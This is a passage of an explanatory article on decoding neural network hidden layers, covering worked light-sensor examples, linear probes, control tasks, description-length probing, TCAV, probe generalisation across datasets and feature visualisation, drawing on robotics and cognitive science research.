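# Decoding the internal representations of deep neural networks in robotics and cognitive science research

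## Hidden layers and what it means to decode them

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, by passing numbers through several layers of simple arithmetic. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the rules it follows by adjusting the network's internal settings on examples until the outputs are right. Any meaning the numbers between input and output have is a by-product of this process. Decoding is the attempt to find that meaning by recording the numbers as the network runs and recovering from them some property of the input, the world or the task.

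University robotics groups and cognitive scientists both decode hidden layers, but for different reasons. Many robots now run on a single large network, and engineers would like to monitor it and find out why it fails. Cognitive scientists use networks as working models of how a mind could do something. For both groups, it is fairly easy to show that a network contains some piece of information, but much harder to show how the network uses it.

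### A network small enough to work by hand

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting number is the unit's activation, which *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (Storrs and Kriegeskorte, 2019) likens to the firing rate of an idealised neuron. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with more than one hidden layer counts as deep.

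One hidden layer with two units is enough to show the idea. Suppose a small robot has left and right light sensors, and the network should output how much the two readings differ, whichever side is brighter. Hidden unit L gives the left reading a weight of 1 and the right reading a weight of −1, and hidden unit R has the opposite weights. Both units replace a negative sum with zero, and the output adds the two activations.

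| Left and right readings | Activation of L | Activation of R | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 and 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 and 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The activations of a layer together form its activation vector, which is (3, 0) in the top row. Someone who sees only this vector can tell which side was brighter by checking which number is larger. This decoding is correct whenever the readings differ, but the network's output does not depend on which side was brighter. It would still be 3 if the two activations were swapped. No decoder can recover the total amount of light from the vector, because readings of 5 and 2 produce the same vector as readings of 9 and 6.

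A person chose these weights, but in a real network they come from training, which starts with small random weights and corrects them a little at a time. If the weight from L to the output had started at 0.5 instead of 1, readings of 5 and 2 would give an output of 1.5 where it should be 3, a squared error of 2.25. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1.5 − 3) × 3 = −9, so raising the weight lowers the error. Raising it by 0.05 times the size of the slope brings the weight to 0.95 and the output to 2.85. Backpropagation computes these slopes efficiently for every weight in the network, including those that feed the hidden layers, and training repeats the correction over many examples.

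The error in this training procedure measures only the difference between the network's output and the desired output. Hidden units can therefore take any values that produce the right output, so a network's designers usually cannot predict what those units will respond to. Researchers record activations after training, when the weights are normally fixed.

### Image classifiers, language models and robot controllers

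Much of the work that compares networks with brains uses image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and output a score for each category on a fixed list. These are usually convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image. Many units apply the same weights in different places, so a detector for vertical edges works anywhere in the picture. According to Storrs and Kriegeskorte, a good network of this kind typically has ten or more hidden layers and over a million units.

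Hidden layers convert an image's pixels into properties that many images share, such as edges, from which the category is easier to work out. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) uses a greyscale photograph of a cat to show why this is necessary. The photograph has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible grey levels. The number of different images of that size far exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe, so no system could store the category of each one.

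A transformer language model takes text and outputs a score for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It begins by assigning each token a vector, often thousands of numbers long. This vector then runs through the whole network as the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the arithmetic of one layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h for the stream as it enters the layer, it is:

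h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention module, Attn, brings in information from other tokens. The MLP block is a network much like the one with the light sensors, but far wider, and it works on each token's vector separately. Both only add to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vectors plus every contribution so far. A transformer has a separate vector for each token after each layer, so a claim to have decoded something from "the activations" means little unless the layer and token are specified.

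A vision-language-action model, or VLA model, takes camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a transformer already trained on images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The model receives patches of the image as vectors, alongside the vectors for the words. Its output is typically a short list of numbers for how far to move the gripper along each axis, how far to rotate it, and whether to open or close it. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the network runs again. One complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, can involve hundreds of these passes.

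Traditional robot software has separate modules for locating objects, planning a path and driving the motors, and an engineer can log what passes between them. A VLA model has no variable labelled "position of the cup" for the engineer to check. If the gripper of a VLA-controlled robot closes on empty air, the model may have located the cup wrongly, gone for a different object, or made an error only in the last centimetre of the movement. The commands sent to the arm often look much the same in all these cases. Decoding the model's internal representations might distinguish these cases, and might also warn of a failure before the arm knocks anything over.

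### Decoding began with brain scans

The idea came from neuroscience. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues scanned six people with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. During the scans, the people viewed pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes and bottles, as well as nonsense images. The researchers split each person's data in half and tested whether, for example, the response pattern for chairs in one half correlated better with the pattern for chairs in the other half than with the pattern for shoes. The same-category correlation was higher in 96% of these pairwise comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

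Haxby and colleagues tested whether this result depended on a few specialised patches of cortex, such as one that responds strongly to faces and another to houses. When they removed the locations that responded most strongly to either of the categories being compared, accuracy barely changed, at 94%. The information was in the whole pattern, including the weak responses. They acknowledged that it was unclear what sort of information this was, since the patterns might have reflected the brightness or texture of the photographs. To check, they returned to an earlier study that used both photographs and line drawings of faces, houses and chairs. Patterns from one kind of picture identified the category in the other with 96% accuracy. That makes brightness an unlikely explanation, though it does not settle which properties of a chair the cortex responds to.

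Haxby and colleagues compared correlations without training a classifier, but most later studies train one, using a method that Robinson, Quek and Carlson (2023) describe in *Visual Representations*. A learning algorithm receives brain patterns with labels such as "strawberry" and "giraffe" and finds a rule that separates them. The researchers then test the rule on recordings not used in training. If it does reliably better than chance, they conclude that the patterns contain information about the difference. An accuracy of 60%, where chance is 50%, is common for recordings that track brain activity over time, and Robinson and colleagues argue that reliability matters more than how high the accuracy is. Applying the same method to the activations of an artificial network is called probing.

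Artificial networks are much easier to work on than brains. A brain scanner measures blocks of tissue a few millimetres across, each containing a huge number of neurons, whereas researchers can record every unit in a network exactly, for as many inputs as they like. Storrs and Kriegeskorte point out that researchers can also stop and restart the network, retrain it under different conditions, and remove any combination of its parts and put them back. The ability to remove and restore parts matters most for explanation, because experimenters can change an activation and see whether the output changes.

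Access to hidden layers is much of what draws cognitive scientists to neural networks. A theory of how people recognise objects is hard to test until somebody builds a system that implements it and runs it on real pictures. For example, vision scientists had long debated how much recognition is possible in a single forward sweep, without feedback from later stages to earlier ones. Convolutional networks showed that a great deal is possible. But Storrs and Kriegeskorte warn that matching human performance is weak evidence of matching human computation, since two systems can reach the same answers by different routes. Researchers are therefore interested in comparing the systems' internal patterns as well.

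Researchers do not agree on when such a pattern counts as a "representation". Robinson and colleagues use the word for any neural pattern that goes with a given state, and note that others insist the pattern must also matter for behaviour. The stricter use seems better for explaining a computation. It defines a representation as a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that the rest of the network can use. By that standard, the hidden layer of the light-sensor network carries information about which side is brighter but does not represent it, because the output unit adds L and R and so cannot respond to the difference.

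### Concepts as directions

With thousands of numbers in each vector, researchers need some idea of what form a concept would take. One unit per concept would be convenient, but many units respond to several unrelated things. In the residual stream there is not even much reason to expect it, since, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation there singles out the individual coordinates. The most widely used alternative is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation vector h is roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present:

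h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here φ₁ is the direction for one concept and α₁ is its strength for the current input. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-number vectors. If "dogs" has the vector (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" has (0.6, 1.8), then the vector for "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5).

One can measure how much "dogs" there is in a vector by projecting the vector onto the "dogs" direction. This means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, adding up the results, and dividing by the same calculation for "dogs" with itself. For "dogs jump" this gives 4.75 / 4.09, or about 1.16, when the true strength is 1. The excess comes from "jump", whose direction is not quite perpendicular to that of "dogs". Some such overlap is unavoidable if a network stores more concepts than it has units, as the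 superposition hypothesis proposes. The errors can stay small when there are many dimensions and few concepts are active at once, and a weighted sum of activations is then a reasonable decoder.

The best-known early evidence came from word vectors. In 2013 researchers reported that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman", as if there were a single direction for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such results depend on the test. One popular set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one.

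Lee and colleagues also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which every concept a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, on which some do. The strong version is almost certainly false, because researchers have found some concepts, such as the days of the week, arranged in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, since its defender can always reply that the concept was not one of the "some". As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose making each claim about one concept, in one model, at one location, on one set of data. Such claims are narrower than a general law about neural networks, but an experiment can prove them wrong.

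A sum of concepts can describe what is in a sentence but miss how the parts fit together. Addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. A model could give "cats as subject" and "cats as object" separate directions, but McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models do this, because it would take a direction for every combination of word and position.

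### What an explanation would have to contain

Even a complete list of the concepts in a network's activations would not explain what the network computes. In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr set out three levels at which we must understand any machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as the example.

The top level is the problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. A cash register adds because only addition meets shoppers' expectations that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods doesn't matter, and that returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is the procedure, which includes how the machine represents numbers and the steps it carries out on them, such as adding the rightmost digits and carrying. The bottom level is the physical implementation. A child with a pencil can follow the same procedure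 as the machine on entirely different hardware.

Marr thought the choice of representation mattered a great deal because it determines which information is easy to extract. The decimal numeral 37 and the binary numeral 100101 contain the same information, but powers of ten are easier to recognize in decimal and powers of two are easier to recognize in binary. The same applies to activations. The pixels of a photograph already contain all the information a classifier can extract about the cat in it, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could detect the cat directly from the pixels. Decoding a property from a hidden layer is therefore interesting mainly when a simple decoder can do it.

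Marr's levels also apply to the light-sensor network. At the top level, the problem is to find the size of the difference between two readings. At the middle level, the procedure is to compute the difference in each direction, set negative results to zero and add the two results. Another network might solve the same problem by subtracting the smaller reading from the larger. At the bottom level are the particular weights of L and R and the chip that does the multiplying. A decoder that reads off the brighter side gives only part of the middle level, because it shows something about what the hidden layer contains but nothing about the steps that follow. Marr urged "extreme caution" in drawing conclusions about algorithms and representations from recordings of neurons, particularly before one has a clear idea of what information the task requires. That information is easy to work out for two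 light sensors, but nobody has a full list of it for a robot clearing a table.

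## Training a probe and checking what its accuracy means

The most common decoder is a probe, a small model trained to predict a labelled property from the activations of a frozen network. The network's weights stay fixed so that training the probe does not change those activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Unlike a thermometer, a probe learns, and its own learning may account for part of a high accuracy. Much of the work on probing has gone into separating the probe's contribution from the network's.

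### Fitting a probe to each layer

Suppose researchers want to know whether an image classifier, trained only to name objects, also represents whether a scene is indoors. They label a few thousand photographs "indoors" or "outdoors", run each one through the frozen network, and save the activation vector from every layer they want to compare. They then fit a separate probe to each layer using some of the photographs, choose its settings on others, and measure its accuracy on a third, held-out set. Robotics groups do the same with vision-language-action (VLA) models, using labels such as whether the gripper holds an object.

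For a yes-or-no property the probe is usually a logistic regression:

y = sigmoid(Wh + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector, W holds one weight for each unit, b is a constant, and y is the probability the probe gives to "yes". If t is 1 when the true label is "yes" and 0 when it is "no", the loss on one example is:

loss = −[t log y + (1 − t) log(1 − y)]

In the light-sensor network, a probe for "the left side is brighter" could have weights of 1 and −1, with b at zero. For the activations (3, 0), Wh + b is 3 and y is about 0.95. The loss is 0.05 if the left side was brighter and 3.05 if it was not, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Training adjusts W and b to lower the average loss, usually with a penalty on large weights. The fitted W is a direction in activation space, so a linear probe is a natural test of the linear representation hypothesis.

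With more than two categories, a function called softmax replaces the sigmoid and turns one score per category into probabilities that add up to 1. For a quantity such as distance, researchers often use ridge regression, which minimises

Σ(t − Wh − b)² + λ‖W‖²

where t is now the true quantity and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Without this penalty, a regression on thousands of activations can easily fit noise. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the property that the probe predicts. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron or MLP, has one or more hidden layers of its own between the activations and the prediction.

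Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and trained the probes to predict the same categories. At the input, the probe was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks of layers, 77% after the eighth, and 31% after the last. It fell at almost every block, even though the network was trained only to make its final output correct. The pixels already contain all the information the network has about the category, so the error falls because a linear probe can read that information more easily from deeper layers.

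Early layers produce too many activations for a probe to handle, so Alain and Bengio pooled each ResNet-50 feature over the whole image. Pooling shrinks the early layers most and removes nearly all information about where things are, which probably explains part of those layers' low probe accuracy.

Layer comparisons can also help engineers. *Reading a neural network's mind* (Hardesty, 2017) describes work at MIT and the Qatar Computing Research Institute on speech recognition and translation networks. In the speech network, lower layers were better at distinguishing the slightly different "t" sounds in "tea", "tree" and "but", which are all spelled the same way. In the translation network, lower layers did well on parts of speech and higher layers on meaning. However, the higher layers of the half that produces the translation did poorly on word forms such as tense. When the researchers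 retrained the network to do better on these, its English-to-German accuracy rose by 3 percent.

### Measuring whether the output responds to a direction

An ordinary probe shows that a property can be read from a network's activations, but not whether the network's output depends on it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added a way to measure that dependence. Their method, TCAV, starts with a set of pictures that illustrate a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept pictures.

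The next step is to run photographs of zebras through the network. If z(h) is the network's raw score for "zebra" as a function of the layer's activations, the sensitivity for one photograph is:

S = ∇z(h) · v

This is the slope of the zebra score for a very small step in the "striped" direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive, so 80 positive slopes in 100 photographs give 0.8. The score does not depend on the size of the slopes, so a concept that barely affects the output can score as high as one that dominates it.

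Even a random set of pictures produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore refit each concept's direction, typically 500 times, against different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This check removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for recognising zebras. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) lists TCAV among methods that offer no statement of statistical confidence. That seems too harsh given the t-test, although the test does not limit false findings when researchers search through many groups of units. The 2026 paper limits them by arranging a layer's units in a tree of clusters and testing from the top down, with stricter thresholds for smaller clusters.

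Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check independently. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it relied on. For cabs, all four relied more on the image than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this result. Fifty people then used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more. They were right only 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

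A network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina often graded mild cases one level too high. TCAV showed that its "mild" score was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next level up, which fits the error.

A slope describes only the effect of a tiny step along a direction, so it does not show what would happen if experimenters removed the direction altogether. The vector also picks up whatever the example pictures have in common, a weakness it shares with ordinary probes. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits.

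### High scores from guessing and from near-copies

Researchers should report a probe's accuracy alongside the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common answer. If 950 of 1,000 test photographs show indoor scenes, always answering "indoors" is right 95% of the time without looking at any activations. A probe with 96% accuracy makes 10 fewer mistakes, and it might recognise only 10 of the 50 outdoor scenes.

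The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids this problem. It is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives two positive cases scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative cases scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe that gives every case the same score ties every pair and gets 0.5, however common the positives are. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses AUROC to decide which layer of a language model to read.

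A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when positive cases are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of positive cases and flags 10% of negative ones. If only 10 cases in 1,000 are positive, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. AUROC also doesn't show where to set the alarm threshold, which anyone who deploys the detector has to decide.

Accuracy on held-out data can be misleadingly high when the test examples are not independent of the training examples. Suppose researchers record 20 robot rollouts of 200 camera frames each and label every frame by whether its rollout eventually succeeded. They have 4,000 frames but only 20 independent labels. If they split the frames at random, most test frames will have near-identical neighbours in the training set. A probe can then score close to 100% by identifying which rollout each frame came from, even if the activations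 contain no information about success in general.

Splitting the data by rollout, so that all frames from one attempt stay in the same set, removes this shortcut. For text, the equivalent is to split by author or source. A cue that all the recordings share can still mislead the probe. If the robot happened to fail only in dim light, a probe that detected brightness would appear to detect failure. Fixing this requires collecting data that includes successes in dim light and failures in bright light.

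### Probes that learn the task themselves

A network with random weights is a useful baseline because it has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio trained probes on an untrained network given images of handwritten digits. The probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in a later layer because the random layers happened to transform the pixels into a form that suited a linear classifier. Any claim that training produced a representation therefore requires probe accuracy on the trained network well above this kind of baseline.

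Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made the same comparison for language using ELMo, a model that gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. A linear probe on ELMo's first contextual layer was 97.2% accurate. When the contextual layers had random weights but still used ELMo's own word vectors as input, a linear probe still reached 96.3%. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can usually predict its tag.

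Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "love" might always be tagged as an adverb. Nothing ELMo has learned about grammar helps with these tags, so the probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

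| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, so using a linear probe does not by itself prevent the problem. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer to 10 units reduced memorising with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, did not reliably reduce it.

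Selectivity also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second contextual layer, at 96.6%, than on the first, and hardly more accurate than on the untrained network. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4, than on the first (26.0) or the untrained network (20.6). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely on something closer to grammar.

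The results were less clear on a harder task, in which the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. One MLP was 92.3% accurate, compared with 89.0% for a simpler probe, but it scored 93.0% on the random version of the task, so its selectivity was −0.7. After tuning their probes for selectivity, Hewitt and Liang still found MLPs more accurate, and concluded that the simpler probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but the probe's accuracy may still reflect information in the representation.

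Researchers still use the untrained comparison. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine image classifiers, and subtracted the score for random weights. The difference varied across networks. They point out that trained and random weights differ in many ways at once, so one can learn little from the gap alone about what training changed. They therefore copied one property of the trained weights at a time into a random layer.

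### Counting the bits a probe needs

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard it is to reach a given accuracy, instead of comparing accuracies. Alice has both the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, each label takes −log₂ p bits to send, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A label with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and a label with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits.

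Bob does not start with a trained probe, and the cost of giving him one has to count as well. In the version called online coding, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any help from a probe. Both of them train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is:

L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next batch)

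where n₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ comes from the probe trained on the first i batches. If the activations follow a simple rule, the probe finds it early and the later batches are cheap. If the probe has to memorise, it goes on predicting badly for a long time and the total grows. A second version, variational coding, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights directly, and it gave similar results.

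Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with an MLP that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the MLP's accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, a modest gap. The variational description lengths were 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, compared with about 5,100 for sending the tags with no learning.

The contrast was sharper at the bottom layer of ELMo, where each word has the same vector in every sentence. The probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can depend on the sentence. The real tags still had a shorter description length, at 163 kilobits against 267. Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed changed which of the first two contextual layers had the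 higher accuracy, but their description lengths stayed clearly different.

The trained network's advantage in description length can be smaller than expected. For labelling the grammatical relation between two words, the description length was 158 kilobits with plain word vectors, 103 with untrained contextual layers on top, and 80 with trained ones. Random mixing of neighbouring words thus accounts for about 70% of the reduction. Without the untrained network for comparison, one might attribute the whole reduction to ELMo's training.

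### The dispute over simple and powerful probes

Marr's point about representation is a reason to use simple probes. A powerful enough decoder could detect a cat from the raw pixels, so its success on a hidden layer is weak evidence that the network has made this information easier to decode.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue the opposite: researchers should always use the best probe they can train. They begin from the common description of probing as measuring how much information a representation R contains about a property T. Information theory already has a definition of this quantity, mutual information:

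I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. H(T | R) cannot be calculated directly, but a probe's expected loss in bits is never lower than it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the representation contains about the property, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

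In their English part-of-speech data, the entropy of the tags, H(T), was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors contain at least roughly 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 1 bit would have given a lower bound of only 2.61 bits. On this view, learning the task is the same as finding the information in the representation.

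Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because knowing a language involves memorising a great many words. They also disagree with Hewitt and Liang about an example in which the MLP tended to mistake words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLP was combining cues in ways ELMo did not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer mistakes overall, so the weaker probe would mislead researchers more often.

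Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove that, under the information-theoretic argument, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, provided that different sentences get different vectors. This condition almost certainly holds, so in principle one can recover the sentence from its vectors. A perfect probe would therefore measure how predictable English grammar is from English sentences rather than anything about BERT.

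Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment showed that real probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's, because they also identify the word, but in Turkish the estimate for BERT was 4.2% lower. The probe did not have enough training data to extract everything. For grammatical relations, BERT did better in every language, though by 12% at most. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field should define "ease of extraction" properly, but they leave that work to others. Description length is one candidate, since it rises when a probe needs more examples or more weights.

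The dispute was still open in 2026, according to Spiridonov and colleagues, but the two sides are partly asking different questions. A powerful probe estimates what information is present, while a simple probe tests whether that information is in a convenient form. The simple probe is usually more useful for explaining a computation, because later layers have only limited processing left to do. However, a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent, since those later layers are nonlinear and may use information that the probe cannot detect. It makes sense to report results from both kinds of probe, as Spiridonov and colleagues do by starting with a linear decoder and gradually making it larger.

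### What happens when the data change

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) gives a recent example of a probe that seems accurate until it is tested on different data. The study examined whether language models represent how well a person writes in a foreign language, regardless of which language it is. It used 6,049 learner essays from nine collections in seven languages, graded on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. The researchers applied five kinds of linear and nonlinear probe to seven embedding models, which turn a whole text into a vector.

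They scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect grading. It penalises an error of two levels four times as much as an error of one. When they mixed all the essays and held out a fifth for testing, the average score was 0.587. When they held out a whole collection at a time, it fell to 0.379, a drop of 35%. A baseline that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length scored 0.141 below the probes in the first test, but only 0.043 below them in the second.

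The uneven spread of grades in the collections may explain this. In the Italian one, 775 of the 806 essays are at levels A2 or B1. In one of the English ones, only one of 488 essays is below B1. A probe can therefore guess the grade fairly well by recognising the language or the exam topic, without judging the writing. Performance fell for all five kinds of probe, so using a more powerful one did not help.

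These results do not prove that the models lack a general representation of proficiency. Five of the nine collections are each the only one in their language, so holding one of those out removes all the training essays in that language. There might also be a general direction that the probes missed because easier cues were available.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) supports this possibility in a different setting, with probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one task largely failed to separate correct from incorrect answers on another. Linear probes still did well when researchers trained and tested them on the same task, so the information was still there, but its relationship to the label had changed.

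Probes for truth have shown a similar weakness. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes a 2025 result by Levinstein and Herrmann, in which some probes trained to separate true statements from false ones failed when the statements contained a negation. These probes probably detect something that only correlates with truth in their training sentences.

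*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests probes meant to detect harmful requests. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly did better than a method that uses only the words. On an independent set of prompts, the probes lost much of that advantage and flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also did not carry over to another.

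A falling score does not always mean a worse representation, because the new data may simply make the property harder to infer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, separates the two explanations with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best R² achievable from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best achievable from all of it. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

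share = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. Each study's proper weight depends on its sampling error, which the network receives, and on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the network has to infer. A probe for the combined weight of the studies had an R² of 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on data where sampling error mattered more. The floor, which is the R² from the sampling errors alone, rose from 0.01 to 0.09, and the ceiling, which is the highest R² the data allowed, fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe therefore recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling (0.63/0.81) before the change and 82% (0.31/0.38) after it, so its R² fell because the data had become less informative, not because the representation had deteriorated.

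Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly because the task was artificial. For real networks, researchers have to estimate it, and an estimate that is too low makes the probe look better than it is. The floor is easier to apply. Garg used one to re-examine four well-known claims that language models represent geography, the state of an Othello board, the truth of statements, and the demographics of their users. Some of the claims held up against a floor computed from the input text alone, but the text largely explained others.

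## Finding concepts without labels: neurons and sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concepts that researchers have labeled. If they label photographs "indoors" or "outdoors", they will learn how well a layer separates the two, but not that the same layer also responds to faces. With other methods, researchers first pick a unit or a direction in the network, then find which inputs activate it, and only then try to name it.

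### What excites a single unit

The simplest version needs only a large collection of inputs. Researchers run them through the network, record one unit's activation for each, and look at the inputs with the highest values. If the top nine photographs all show the fronts of buses, the unit might be a bus detector. But it might also respond to large windows, or to any big rectangle on a road, and the collection may contain no pictures that would distinguish between these explanations.

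Feature visualisation gets around the limits of the collection by synthesising an image that excites the unit. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), a group that included the roboticist Hod Lipson, did this in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. Their procedure starts from a random image x and repeats one step:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Here a is the unit's activation, ∂a/∂x is its slope with respect to each pixel, and η sets the step size. Backpropagation computes the slopes, as in training, but the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. In the light-sensor network, the slope of L's activation is 1 for the left reading and −1 for the right. With η at 1, readings of 5 and 2 become 6 and 1, then 7 and 0, while L's activation rises from 3 to 5 to 7. The final input shows that L responds to light that is stronger on the left than on the right.

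The function r keeps the image from straying too far from natural images. Without it, the procedure tends to produce an image that looks like static to a person but activates the unit more than any photograph does. Yosinski and colleagues shrank the pixel values a little at each step, blurred the image occasionally, and zeroed pixels that were faint or contributed little to the activation. A synthesised image therefore depends on r as well as on the unit.

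The group also built a tool that displayed a network's activations live as someone moved in front of a webcam. One detector in the fifth convolutional layer responded to the faces of people and animals, even though the network had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories that do not include "face". Probes that took their labels from those categories would have missed it.

*Network Dissection* (2017), by Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT, replaced the researcher's eye with a measurement. They assembled 63,305 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A "unit" here means all the units that share one set of weights, so it produces a map of activations across the picture. Bau and colleagues gave each unit a threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of locations across all the images. They then compared the region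 above the threshold, M, with the region that people had labelled with a concept, C:

IoU = area of (M and C) / area of (M or C)

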